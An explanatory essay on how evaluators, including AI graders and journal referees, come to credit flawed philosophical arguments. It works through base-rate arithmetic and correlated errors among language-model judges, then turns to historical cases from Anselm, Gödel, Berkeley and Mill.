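# When evaluators credit persuasive but flawed philosophical arguments from AI

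## What is false recognition, and how common would it be?

False recognition is the mistake of crediting a flawed argument as a real contribution to philosophy. (Psychologists use the same term for a memory error.) Journal referees, students, ethics committees and AI systems that grade essays can all make this mistake. Philosophers were making it long before computers wrote anything, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write philosophical prose on request, so there are more arguments to evaluate.

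Some of that prose has reached the journals. In *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, Noichl (2026) bases the estimate in the title on running an AI-text detector on nearly 12,000 published philosophy papers. In August 2026, the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by an AI, hoping to start a debate (Linacre, *Philosophically speaking*, 2026). By the end of the month, the journal had decided to prohibit AI-authored content, according to Daily Nous, a news site for the philosophy profession.

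Neither fact shows that anyone credited a bad argument, since an AI can write a good one. But an evaluator (any person, group or AI system that decides whether to credit an argument) now faces many arguments of very mixed quality, so it matters how reliably the evaluator's approval indicates a good one.

### What it takes for an argument to hold up

An argument offers one or more statements, called premises, as evidence for another statement, called the conclusion. One example is "The pavement is wet, so it rained in the night." Stanford's teaching page *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* divides arguments into two kinds. In a deductive argument, the author claims that the premises guarantee the conclusion, while in an inductive argument, the author claims only that they give it some support. The pavement argument is inductive, because a street-cleaning lorry might have wet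 the pavement instead.

A deductive argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. A valid argument can have absurd premises, as in this example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. A sound argument is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion is always true.

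One of the encyclopedia's examples of a sound argument is this: all tigers are mammals; no mammals have scales; therefore no tigers have scales. The argument is valid and its conclusion is true, but it is not sound, because the second premise is false. Pangolins are mammals, and scales cover most of their bodies. The slip does no harm in an entry about logical form, and it is easy to repair (all tigers are cats; no cats have scales). It is still a fair small-scale example of false recognition, because the form is correct, the conclusion is obviously right, and nothing on the page gives a reader reason to doubt the second premise.

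Soundness is an awkward test for philosophy, though, because much philosophical reasoning relies on analogies, thought experiments and appeals to the best explanation, which don't guarantee their conclusions. Nobody can look up whether a premise about free will is true, either. A looser test works better. An argument holds up if its premises are credible and support its conclusion as strongly as it claims. "This lottery has a million tickets and one winner, so this ticket will almost certainly lose" holds up. If "almost certainly" is changed to "certainly", the argument fails, even though the premise is the same. Many philosophical arguments fail this way, by stating their conclusions with more certainty than their premises support.

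### False conclusions, failed arguments and old arguments

Crediting an argument with a false conclusion is not always false recognition. If a lottery ticket wins, the prediction that it would lose was false, but the argument for that prediction still held up, and an evaluator who credited it did nothing wrong. With a deductive argument, however, anyone who disagrees with the conclusion is committed to calling the argument unsound, which means that a premise is false or the conclusion does not follow, as the philosopher James Pryor points out in *Vocabulary Describing Arguments*. Pryor adds that in philosophy it is never enough just to announce that the conclusion is wrong.

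The reverse case is a failed argument for a true conclusion, as in the tiger example. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another: every pope lives in the Vatican, John Paul II lives there, and so he must be a pope. Every statement in it was true while he was pope, but the reasoning is invalid because it would also show that any Swiss Guard living in the Vatican is a pope. Crediting this argument is false recognition even though the evaluator ends up believing something true. Exposing the flaw removes one reason for the conclusion but does not refute it.

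A reader may also mistake an old argument for a new one. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about science and reads that past regularities cannot justify trust in future ones unless one already assumes that the future will resemble the past. David Hume made that argument in the eighteenth century. It may well hold up, and the reader is wrong only about who came up with it. A literature search will correct that mistake but will not reveal the flaw in a new argument, so it is best to treat the two errors separately.

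### The missing answer key

Counting an evaluator's errors requires knowing the right answers, and nobody knows them for conceptual questions. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines these as questions with no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method for settling them, but on which people can make progress by weighing arguments. Ethics, free will and consciousness raise many such questions. Whether a compound causes cancer is not a conceptual question. Neither is whether a fast method exists for factoring large numbers, because mathematicians agree on what a proof would look like, even if they may be stuck on the problem for a century.

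Philosophers disagree about conclusions, and very often about which arguments fail. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless assume that arguments are easier to rate than conclusions. They observe that few of the big debates have ever been settled, but that both sides will often agree that a particular argument is important, which is why textbooks mostly teach arguments. They collected 951 critiques of philosophical and political positions and rated each by hand on several scales, including how central the point under attack is, how well the attack succeeds and whether its claims are correct.

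One of the positions shows what a hidden flaw looks like. It concerns the traditional doctrine that nobody can derive an "ought" from premises that only describe how things are. The would-be counterexample runs:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Whatever Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, and both premises look like plain description. The tempting reply that premise 1 already contains an "ought" is wrong, because premise 1 only reports what somebody believes, and a person can report a belief without sharing it. Three human raters gave this reply overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. The AI model Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9, which is false recognition of a critique. A better reply challenges premise 2. Saying that all of Dahlia's beliefs are true includes saying that whenever she believes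 people ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a moral claim worded as a description. The same three raters scored that reply between 0.95 and 1.

A reader who fell for the first reply will probably abandon it after seeing the second. This suggests a working definition of a flaw as a fault that informed people acknowledge once someone points it out. The flaw in the scaly mammals example easily meets this definition. Cooper and colleagues used a similar process when their raters' scores diverged sharply. The raters discussed the case, and any who had overlooked a point could add a revised score alongside the original.

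The standard has limits. Informed people can accept a bad objection. The first reply to Aunt Dahlia, for example, might persuade everyone in a seminar until somebody answers it. Their acceptance therefore counts for more after they have heard a defence of the argument. A whole field may also share an assumption so deeply that its members dismiss any critic who points it out. Finally, no one can certify that an argument is free of flaws, because it may have one that everybody would accept but nobody has found yet.

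Informed people often stay divided even after seeing all the relevant evidence and arguments, typically because one camp trusts an intuition that the other does not. In those cases, the standard gives no answer. People can also dispute who counts as "informed", since a phenomenologist and a logician may each reject the other's corrections. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge some subjectivity in their own scores, and Emery Cooper alone supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings. Any error rate based on this standard therefore covers only the clearer failures and leaves out contested philosophical cases.

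### Two ways to be wrong

An evaluator can also make the opposite error, called missed recognition, by rejecting or overlooking an argument that holds up. An evaluator's false-positive rate is the share of flawed arguments it credits, and its hit rate is the share of arguments that hold up that it credits. Both rates are needed to judge an evaluator, because crediting every argument gives a perfect hit rate and crediting none gives a false-positive rate of zero.

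Noichl's detector has the same two numbers, although it looks for AI text rather than bad reasoning. Noichl adjusted it until it flagged 1% of papers from 2021 and 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. On its makers' test set, the detector catches 99.7% of AI texts at that false-positive rate. Noichl could adjust it this way because he had a set of papers whose status he already knew. Evaluators of philosophy have no such set unless someone builds one, for instance by planting arguments with known flaws among the real ones.

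### What AI changes

The most measurable change is in the number of submissions. At *Organization Science*, a management journal, submissions have risen 42% since ChatGPT's release, according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals*. The Substack essay *time for slow philosophy*, citing the same journal's findings, adds that AI-generated text accounts for more than the entire increase, which implies that people are submitting fewer papers of their own than before. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) looked at many journals. Those that received fewer than 15 submissions a quarter in 2025 had 81% more in the first quarter of 2026, while those that received over 1,500 had 20% more. The post cautions that this difference proves nothing by itself. In philosophy the evidence is more anecdotal. Justin Weinberg's *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's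 Response to the Use of AI in Research* (2026) describes AI-generated submissions flooding some journals, and Noichl finds them flooding preprint servers too.

Fluency is the second change. Writing a clear paper on a hard subject used to require at least a rough understanding of it, so good prose was evidence of good thinking. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says in Marketplace's *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* (2026) that AI makes articles look polished while "the underlying argument isn't quite there". The philosopher Seth Lazar, whom Weinberg quotes in *New* (2026), an announcement of a book series, speaks of systems that can "one-shot a superficially-plausible philosophy paper", meaning produce one at the first attempt. False recognition mainly concerns papers that read well, and not all AI-heavy papers do. The editors of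 *Organization Science* found that writing quality in their submissions had fallen, as WashU reports, and the journal rejects most of the AI-heavy papers.

The third change is that a text can be produced without anyone taking care over it. In a passage in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, argues that readers have limited time and so need evidence about which evidence to look at. An expert's labour over a text is evidence of that kind. Someone who prompts a model and then approves the result has only agreed with the text, which takes much less thought than finding the words. The forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* makes the related argument that an author who asserts something in public stakes some reputation on it, which lets other people track how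 reliable that author is.

One reader who commented on Schwitzgebel's argument described struggling with a difficult passage from Claude and having no confidence that it made sense at all. The reader realised that they had always assumed difficult passages by human authors made sense and would be worth the effort.

Schwitzgebel concedes that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. He also claims that human experts think better than language models, but this drew objections in the same discussion and may not stay true. Dale Miller argued there that once a journal such as *Ethics* has accepted a paper, the acceptance is such strong evidence of quality that the author's identity hardly matters. He is right if acceptance remains strong evidence. That depends on both the referees' error rates and what authors submit, and the arithmetic is not intuitive.

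### How many credited arguments hold up

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It needs one more quantity, the base rate, which is the share of submitted arguments that hold up before anyone judges them. Write *b* for the base rate, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-positive rate. Then, among the arguments that the evaluator credits,

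share that holds up = (*b* × *h*) / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

All the inputs below are illustrative. Nobody has measured the base rate for AI-written philosophy, and we would need experiments to learn how often real readers err.

Suppose the base rate is 5%, so that of 1,000 arguments, 50 hold up and 950 are flawed. An evaluator with a hit rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% would credit 40 of the good arguments and 190 of the flawed ones. Of the 230 credited arguments, 40, or 17%, would hold up.

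This evaluator correctly judges four in five arguments, whether they are good or flawed, but about five in six of its endorsements are still mistakes because flawed arguments outnumber good ones by 19 to 1. Before judgment, the odds that an argument holds up are 1 to 19. The evaluator's approval multiplies those odds by *h*/*f*, here 80/20 or 4, which gives 4 to 19. Approval is therefore informative, but an approved argument is still more likely to be flawed than good.

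The result depends heavily on the base rate. With the same evaluator, 80% of the credited arguments hold up at a base rate of 50%, half at 20%, and about 4% at 1%. The higher figures suit anyone who thinks current models do philosophy well, or who is judging a shortlist that an expert has already screened. The number of flawed arguments matters too. Suppose the 50 good arguments stay the same and the number of flawed ones doubles to 1,900. The evaluator now credits 380 flawed arguments along with the same 40 good ones, so the share that holds up drops below 10%, even though the evaluator is no less accurate on either kind of argument.

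### A second opinion

The obvious remedy is to have a second evaluator, with the same two rates, review only the 230 arguments that the first one credited. If the two evaluators' errors are independent, the second credits 32 of the 40 good arguments and 38 (20%) of the 190 flawed ones. Of the 70 arguments that both evaluators credit, 32 (46%) are good.

That result depends almost entirely on the evaluators' independence. Suppose instead that the second evaluator credits 60% of the flawed arguments that the first one credited. It then passes 114 of them, and only 32 of the 146 arguments that both evaluators credit hold up, or 22%. The second evaluator may still be exactly as accurate as the first over the whole thousand, but its mistakes overlap with the first one's. Its approval therefore multiplies the odds that an argument holds up by only 1.33, compared with 4 for an independent evaluator.

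There is good reason to expect such overlap with AI evaluators. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models on multiple-choice tests and found that when two models both missed a question, they often chose the same wrong answer. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, did so on more than 99% of the questions that both missed. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, so progress alone may not solve the problem.

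*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 was right. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

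None of these studies involved philosophy, and the 60% in the example does not come from them. The researchers could also detect the overlap in errors because exam questions have answer keys. Without one, a panel of AI judges that all approved the same flawed philosophical argument would look exactly like a panel that had recognised a good one. Human referees from the same few graduate programmes presumably share some blind spots too, though judging by the forecasting figures, people's errors seem to overlap a good deal less.

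### Picking the survivor

Someone who wants support for a favourite conclusion could ask a model for 20 different arguments, try each on an evaluator and keep one that passes. If all 20 are flawed and each has an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that they all fail is 0.8^20, or about 1%. So at least one passes about 99% of the time, and on average four do.

A colleague who sees only the argument that passed, and hears that a careful reader approved it, learns almost nothing about whether it is good, because a batch with no good arguments would nearly always have produced an approved one too. The colleague also needs to know how many arguments came before it. This calculation assumes that the 20 arguments are really different. Twenty rewordings of one argument tend to pass or fail together, so the chance that at least one passes falls back towards 20%.

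A stricter evaluator makes false recognition slower to occur but doesn't prevent it. With a false-positive rate of 2%, an evaluator has a 33% chance of crediting at least one argument in a batch of 20 flawed ones, and that chance reaches 99% with 228 arguments. A language model can write that many separate arguments in an afternoon, while a human author would need a career.

Journals offer the same incentive to anyone who submits in bulk. At *Organization Science*, papers that were mostly AI-generated were a third as likely as others to be invited to revise and resubmit, but 3.2% of them were. As *time for slow philosophy* points out, an author who can write more than three times as many papers with AI will probably get more invitations. If the decisions are independent, 22 submissions at 3.2% each give a better than even chance of at least one invitation. This calculation counts all invitations,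 including any that are deserved.

### The price of strictness

A stricter standard increases the share of credited arguments that are good. An evaluator with a hit rate of 40% and a false-positive rate of 2% would credit 20 good arguments and 19 flawed ones from the original 1,000, so 51% of the arguments it credits would be good. It would also miss 30 of the 50 good arguments, compared with 10 for the lenient evaluator.

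| Who judges the 1,000 arguments | Good credited (of 50) | Flawed credited (of 950) | Share of credited that holds up | Good missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lenient evaluator | 40 | 190 | 17% | 10 |
| Two lenient evaluators, independent errors | 32 | 38 | 46% | 18 |
| Two lenient evaluators, overlapping errors | 32 | 114 | 22% | 18 |
| One strict evaluator | 20 | 19 | 51% | 30 |

On these numbers, adding a second lenient reader whose errors are independent of the first's gives almost as high a purity as using the strict reader, and far fewer good arguments are lost. If the two lenient readers' errors overlap, just as many good arguments are lost as with independent errors, but purity improves very little.

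Stricter evaluation can also fail to increase the share of accepted arguments that hold up. The strict evaluator in the table cut its hit rate by half and its false-positive rate by nine tenths, so it must be telling good arguments from bad ones fairly well near the top of its scale. If an evaluator instead rejected a random half of the arguments it would have accepted, its hit rate would be 40% and its false-positive rate 10%. The ratio between them would still be 4 and the share that holds up would still be 17%, but the evaluator would have rejected 20 more good arguments.

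How strict an evaluator should be depends on how the judgment will be used. Noichl accepted a 1% false-positive rate because he wanted a picture of the whole field and worried as much about missing AI text as about wrongly flagging human text. He contrasts this with the one in 10,000 reported by Pangram, a commercial detector, and notes that he was not trying to judge individual authors in decisions that could change their lives. Similarly, someone who reads AI-written philosophy for ideas can accept five flawed arguments for every good one, because further thought will take only an evening. Someone about to do something irreversible based on a single argument needs much better odds. Missed recognition is harder to discover afterwards than false recognition, because critics can respond to a flawed paper in print but usually won't respond to a good argument that no one credited.

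## How have flawed philosophical arguments won acceptance, and how were they found out?

Critics' written replies to flawed philosophical arguments go back many centuries and give some idea of how such arguments persuade able readers and how long they last. Four well-documented cases are Anselm's proof that God exists (1078), Kurt Gödel's modern version of that proof (1970), George Berkeley's argument that nothing can exist without a mind to conceive of it (1710), and John Stuart Mill's argument that happiness is desirable because people desire it (1861). A computer program found the mistake in Gödel's proof, and one extra clause repairs it. Philosophers still disagree about what the mistake was in each of the other three, and some deny that there was one.

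### Anselm's proof and the lost island

An ontological argument tries to establish God's existence by reason alone, without observing the world. The first and best-known one comes from Anselm of Canterbury, who thought of God as something than which nothing greater can be conceived. His target was "the fool" who denies that there is any such being. In the translation quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments*, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

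1. The fool understands the words "something than which nothing greater can be conceived".
2. Whatever a person understands exists in that person's understanding.
3. So this being exists at least in the fool's understanding.
4. One can also conceive of it as existing in reality, which is greater.
5. So if it existed only in the understanding, one could conceive of something greater than it.
6. But nobody can conceive of anything greater than it.
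7. So it exists in reality too.

The premises of the ontological argument seem to be harmless remarks about what it means to understand a phrase, and anyone who accepts them but rejects the conclusion seems to contradict themselves. René Descartes defended similar arguments in the seventeenth century, and Gottfried Leibniz thought Descartes had left out only a proof that a supremely perfect being is possible. Bertrand Russell was convinced by the argument as a student in 1894, though he later changed his mind. According to *The Ontological Argument*, he was on his way back from buying a tin of tobacco when he threw it in the air and exclaimed, as he caught it, that the argument was sound.

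The first critic, a monk of Marmoutier named Gaunilo, answered within about a year with *In Behalf of the Fool*. Like Anselm, he believed in God. He objected only to the proof and praised the rest of Anselm's book.

Gaunilo's best-known objection is a parody, an argument with the same form as the one being tested but an absurd conclusion. In his parody, sailors tell of a lost island more excellent than any other land. Anyone can understand that description, so the island exists in the understanding. Existing in reality as well is more excellent, so if the island did not exist, any real country would be more excellent than it. So the island must exist. Gaunilo wrote that if a man offered him this proof in earnest, he would not know which of them was the greater fool.

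Anselm's argument and the island argument have the same form, so either both are valid or neither is. If they are invalid, Anselm's proof fails. If they are valid, a defender of Anselm has to find a premise that is true of the greatest conceivable being but false of the greatest conceivable island.

Anselm replied that his reasoning fits only one thing, and he promised the lost island to anyone who could make it fit another. Elsewhere in the reply he makes a point that might separate God from islands. If a thing does not exist but we can conceive of it existing, we can conceive of it as having a beginning, and the greatest conceivable being could not have a beginning, though an island could. But this is a new argument. Beginnings play no part in the original, so it remains unclear why that argument should work for God and not for islands.

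Alvin Plantinga, a modern defender of ontological arguments, proposed a different way in which islands are unlike God. He argued that "greatest conceivable island" makes no sense because one can always improve an island by adding another palm tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that too many palm trees would spoil an island. It adds that the parody works just as well with the greatest conceivable score on a test that has a maximum score, and presumably nobody thinks that pure reason can prove that someone got full marks.

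Parody shows that an argument is flawed but not what the flaw is. It also depends on the likeness between the two arguments, which people can dispute. Modern verdicts on Gaunilo vary. *Anselm's debate with Gaunilo* quotes the historian R. W. Southern, who credits Gaunilo with identifying the main difficulty in Anselm's argument, and the philosopher Charles Hartshorne, who thought him clever but commonplace.

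Gaunilo also offered a diagnosis. He wrote that Anselm ought first to show that this greatest being really exists somewhere, and only then draw conclusions from its greatness. In modern terms, he accused Anselm of begging the question, or assuming what he set out to prove. Some 700 years later, Immanuel Kant denied that existence is a feature a thing can have in addition to its other features. As *Ontological Argument for the Existence of God* explains his point, a hundred real dollars are the same in number as a hundred imagined ones, and the only difference is that something in reality matches the idea of the real ones. If Kant is right, step 4 is confused, because existing in reality adds nothing to the being that could make it greater.

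Many philosophers accept Kant's view of existence, but it is a substantial theory, and a reader can doubt it while being quite sure that the proof fails. The encyclopedia lists seven faults that philosophers have proposed as the key to why ontological arguments fail, and says that almost all of them require more controversial assumptions than a non-believer needs to reject the arguments. Russell observed that it is much easier to be persuaded that ontological arguments are no good than to say exactly what is wrong with them. His own changes of mind illustrate this. *Russell and the Ontological Argument* (Landini, 2009) describes how he first judged Descartes' version valid but question-begging and later called the argument invalid. Counting the episode with the tobacco tin, he held three incompatible views of it.

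In 1970, David Lewis suggested why the fault in ontological arguments is so hard to locate. He claimed that every ontological argument is either invalid or question-begging, and that many have two closely related readings, one with each fault. Someone who judges the premises on the reading that makes them easy to accept, and the inference on the reading that makes it valid, will not notice a gap even if both checks are careful, because they are checking two different arguments.

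A later family of ontological arguments starts from Leibniz's point about possibility. The first premise is that if God exists, God exists necessarily, meaning in every way the world could have been. The second is that it is possible that God exists. In S5, a standard logic of possibility and necessity, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary, so God exists. The argument is valid, but if the second premise is changed to "it is possible that God does not exist", an equally valid argument concludes that God's existence is impossible. The two conclusions cannot both be true, and the arguments differ only in that premise, so here the parody does show where the trouble is. A defender needs an independent reason to think that God's existence is possible.

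### Gödel's manuscript and the empty property

Kurt Gödel, one of the greatest logicians of the twentieth century, tried to supply that reason. In spring 1970 he asked Dana Scott, a colleague at Princeton, to preserve some of his notes in confidence in case he died. The notes included a sketch of an ontological proof. In *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, Benzmüller and Scott (2025) report that Scott soon described the proof at a seminar, without permission and with a small change of his own. Word spread quickly, and Scott is still embarrassed about it. A fuller manuscript, also dated 1970, turned up later among Gödel's papers.

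The proof concerns "positive" properties, a term that Gödel left undefined and governed by axioms. Simplified, it goes:

1. Of any property and its opposite, exactly one is positive.
2. If a positive property necessarily implies another property, that other property is positive too.
3. A God-like being is one that has every positive property, and being God-like is itself positive.
4. It follows from 1 and 2 that every positive property is one that something could have. So there could be a God-like being.
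5. Necessary existence is positive, so a God-like being would exist necessarily.
6. So, by the logic of possibility and necessity, a God-like being does exist necessarily.

The mistake is in two definitions behind step 5. Gödel used the word "essence" for a property that sums up everything about a thing. In the manuscript, a property is an essence of a thing if it necessarily implies every property that the thing has. A thing then has "necessary existence" if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has that essence. Both definitions sound reasonable, but they lead to a contradiction:

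1. Consider the property of not being identical to oneself. Nothing could have it.
2. A property that nothing could have implies every other property, because there can be no exceptions. Everything that is not identical to itself is a banker, for example, since there are no such things that aren't bankers.
3. So this empty property implies every property that you have, and every property that anything else has. By the manuscript's definition, it is an essence of everything.
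4. So for anything to have necessary existence, there would have to be something that is not identical to itself. That is impossible, so nothing could have necessary existence.
5. Necessary existence is therefore also a property that nothing could have, and so it also implies every other property.
6. But Gödel's axioms make necessary existence positive, along with whatever a positive property implies. So every property is positive.
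7. This contradicts the first axiom, which never allows a property and its opposite to be positive together.

Scott's small change was to require that a thing actually have its essence. Nothing has the empty property, so it cannot be anything's essence, and the derivation of the contradiction fails at step 3. Scott added the clause because he found it natural, without having noticed the contradiction.

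The manuscript's argument is valid, but it cannot be sound because its axioms can never all be true together. It is valid because any conclusion follows from contradictory axioms, including the conclusion that there is no God-like being.

Nobody reported the contradiction until 2013, when an automated theorem prover called Leo-II derived it (Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*). *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta, 2019) describes the crucial step as blind guessing, in which Leo-II filled in a variable with the property of not being identical to oneself and derived the contradiction from there. A human reader would be unlikely to try that substitution, since the property has little apparent connection to the essence of God. People then needed a long time to understand and verify what Leo-II had found.

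The contradiction may also have gone unnoticed for 43 years because the version that spread from Scott's seminar was the repaired one, so many readers may never have checked the faulty definition. Readers also relied on experts. A critic writing for Internet Infidels, a secular website, accepted that the theorems follow from the axioms because Gödel, Scott and three other specialists said so, and objected with a parody instead. The specialists were right, whichever version they had in mind. But the theorems would follow even from contradictory axioms, so agreement that the proof works is no evidence that the axioms are consistent.

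One specialist, Robert Adams, had come close to finding the inconsistency. In an introduction to Gödel's text, he remarked that a property necessarily false of everything would be an essence of everything, and that undesirable conclusions follow, but he did not say that the axioms were inconsistent. Gödel may also have seen the problem, because the missing clause appears in some of his earlier notes, though it is not known whether he left it out deliberately. In a mailing-list thread, *Odifreddi* (2022), Timothy Chow called the inconsistency a minor, fixable bug. Benzmüller replied that, as far as he knew, nobody had found it before Leo-II did. Both seem right, since the bug was easy to fix but specialists had missed it.

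Even with the clause added, Benzmüller and Scott found that the provers could not derive the possibility of a God-like being until the two researchers took literally a footnote in which Gödel allows combinations of "any number" of positive properties. (Scott had avoided the problem by assuming outright that being God-like is positive.) With both changes, the proof succeeds. A program that searches for models, meaning situations in which all the axioms are true, confirmed that the repaired axioms are consistent by finding a model with a single possible world containing a single God-like being.

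That model also hints at a second problem. The axioms, even as Scott repaired them, imply that whatever is true is necessarily true, so nothing could have been otherwise. Logicians call this modal collapse. Howard Sobel discovered it by hand in 1987, and provers later confirmed it. Many philosophers treated it as a reason to change the axioms, but Benzmüller and Scott think Gödel may have welcomed it. So a prover can establish that axioms have a certain consequence, but people still have to decide whether that consequence is absurd.

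In *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, Benzmüller (2026) later proved the results again in a second proof-checking system. These proofs don't show that the axioms are true. The first two axioms imply that a property nothing could have is not positive. An atheist who thinks that nothing could be necessarily omnipotent will therefore deny that necessary omnipotence is positive, so the disagreement about God becomes a disagreement about which properties are positive.

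Theorem provers have caught other errors in philosophers' work besides Gödel's. Kirchner and colleagues report that Branden Fitelson and Edward Zalta used one to find an error in a theorem about Plato's Forms that Zalta and a co-author had left as an exercise for readers of an earlier paper. Daniel Kirchner later showed by computer that a known paradox could return in Zalta's theory of abstract objects unless the theory's rules were stated very carefully, and the theory changed as a result. In all these cases, the philosophy was already written in a formal language or something close to it, whereas most philosophers, including Berkeley and Mill, wrote in ordinary prose.

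### Berkeley's unconceived tree

Berkeley believed that physical things exist only in minds. In *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), and again in his *Three Dialogues* (1713), he was willing to rest the whole case on one challenge, which was to conceive of an object that exists outside every mind. The argument that nobody can do so goes:

1. To show that a tree could exist without any mind conceiving of it, a person must conceive of such a tree.
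2. While the person does this, a mind is conceiving of the tree.
3. So to conceive of an unconceived tree is a contradiction.
4. So it is impossible for a tree to exist unconceived.

In the *Dialogues*, a character named Hylas accepts the challenge and says he is conceiving of such a tree at that moment. His opponent asks whether he can see a thing that is unseen. Hylas says no, and then has to admit that conceiving of an unconceived thing sounds just as contradictory. Any example he offers is one he is thinking about, so each attempted counterexample looks like further evidence for Berkeley.

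The argument was slow to gain an audience. According to *George Berkeley* (2008), the *Treatise* made Berkeley known, but readers did not take its conclusions very seriously. Its influence came through later idealists, who held that reality is in some way mental and were prominent in Britain in the late nineteenth century. The argument's current name, the "Master Argument", dates only from 1974, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to George Berkeley*.

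The usual objection is that Berkeley confuses the act of thinking about a thing with what one thinks about it. *Bishop's Church* gives the example of a laptop, whose owner can conceive of it as existing unconceived, even though the owner conceives of it in doing so. It is trivially true that nobody can conceive of a tree which is, at that moment, unconceived. But Berkeley needs to show that nobody can conceive that there are trees which nobody is thinking about, and anyone can conceive that. The comparison with sight is misleading for the same reason, since people can easily suppose that there are unseen things even though they cannot see them.

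Anyone can think of things existing that they are not thinking of at that moment, even though doing so takes a present thought of their own. Berkeley's reasoning also implies that this is impossible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, if he accepts that result, he has to believe that everything is not only in a mind but in his own mind, now, which he certainly did not believe.

Berkeley's defenders reply that he may not have made this mistake. Some take him to mean that we cannot represent a thing as unconceived because we never experience the property of being unconceived. Samuel Rickless attributes two further premises to him: that people conceive only of ideas, and that ideas cannot exist unconceived. *Bishop's Church* describes Rickless's reading as free of obvious errors in reasoning. But a reader who believes in mind-independent trees has no reason to grant that people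 conceive only of ideas. The argument is invalid on the crude reading, and on Rickless's more generous one it starts from a premise close to its conclusion. Lewis said much the same about ontological arguments.

David Stove, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, thought that the mistake was much bigger than Berkeley. In 1985, as Franklin (2002), in *Stove's Discovery of the Worst Argument in the World*, relates, Stove held a competition to find the worst argument in the world. Half the marks were for how bad the argument was, and half for how many philosophers had endorsed it. He awarded the prize to himself, for this:

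1. We can know things only as they are related to us, or only through our own concepts and ways of perceiving.
2. So we cannot know things as they are in themselves.

The premise amounts to little more than that when we know things, we are the ones who know them. That makes it hard to deny, and a reader who has just agreed to it may not notice that the conclusion claims far more than the premise and does not follow from it. Stove parodied the argument by reasoning that we can eat oysters only under the physiological and chemical conditions that make eating possible, so we cannot eat oysters as they are in themselves. Alan Olding's version is even shorter: "We have eyes, therefore we cannot see."

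Franklin finds the same pattern in some literary theory, sociology of science and relativist ethics. He adds that the bad step often comes after impressive technical material that does not support it but helps it get past readers. For example, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam used a theorem of mathematical logic to argue that causal connections cannot settle what our words refer to. The theorem does not apply to very simple theories, but Putnam does not seem to draw a different conclusion about those. Franklin infers that the theorem only makes readers more willing to accept a version of Stove's argument. His test is a good one, since a premise that could be dropped without changing the author's conclusion was probably not supporting it. But his summary of Putnam is very brief and unsympathetic, and a critic who reduces a long argument to one bad sentence may not have refuted the argument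 itself.

He is more careful about the limits of the diagnosis. He says it is not clear that Kant made the mistake, and that the arguments of the ancient sceptics mostly have a different and more serious core. He also grants that it is a real question how creatures whose perceptions depend on what happens in their heads come to know about the world outside. The argument was "worst" because it jumped from the need to answer that question to the claim that no answer is possible.

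### Mill and the desirable

Mill's case depends on a single word. In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he tries to support the principle that happiness is the one thing desirable as an end. The passage runs roughly:

1. The only proof that an object is visible is that people actually see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it.
2. In the same way, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people actually desire it.
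3. Each person desires his or her own happiness.
4. So each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is a good to all persons taken together.

G. E. Moore attacked step 2 in *Principia Ethica* (1903), and was amazed that Mill had not seen the problem. "Visible" means "able to be seen", but "desirable" means "worth desiring", not "able to be desired", and people desire plenty of things that are not worth desiring. Moore accused Mill of equivocation, which is using one word in two senses within an argument. Step 2 is plausible if "desirable" means "able to be desired", but then nothing follows about what is good. If it means "worth desiring", the comparison with "visible" does not support step 2.

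The three adjectives are so similar in form that the step looks like a point of grammar. Hardly anyone denies that happiness is good, and readers who already agree with a conclusion also have less reason to question the second step. Like the Aunt Dahlia example, the passage appears to get an "ought" from an "is", here by using a suffix.

Mill's defenders point out that he warned readers, at the start of both the book and this chapter, that questions about ultimate ends do not admit of proof in the ordinary sense. In step 2, he presents desire as "evidence", not as a definition. In a 1949 article, Everett Hall argued that Mill never meant "desirable" to mean "able to be desired". On this reading, Mill's point is that our desires are all we have to go on when we ask what is worth having, just as our senses are when we ask what exists, though desires may mislead us, as the senses sometimes do.

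On that reading, Mill's argument is inductive rather than an invalid deduction, which makes it more respectable. It may still fail, because a critic can ask why desire should be evidence of value at all. But that objection disputes a premise, whereas Moore had accused Mill of mistaking the meaning of a word.

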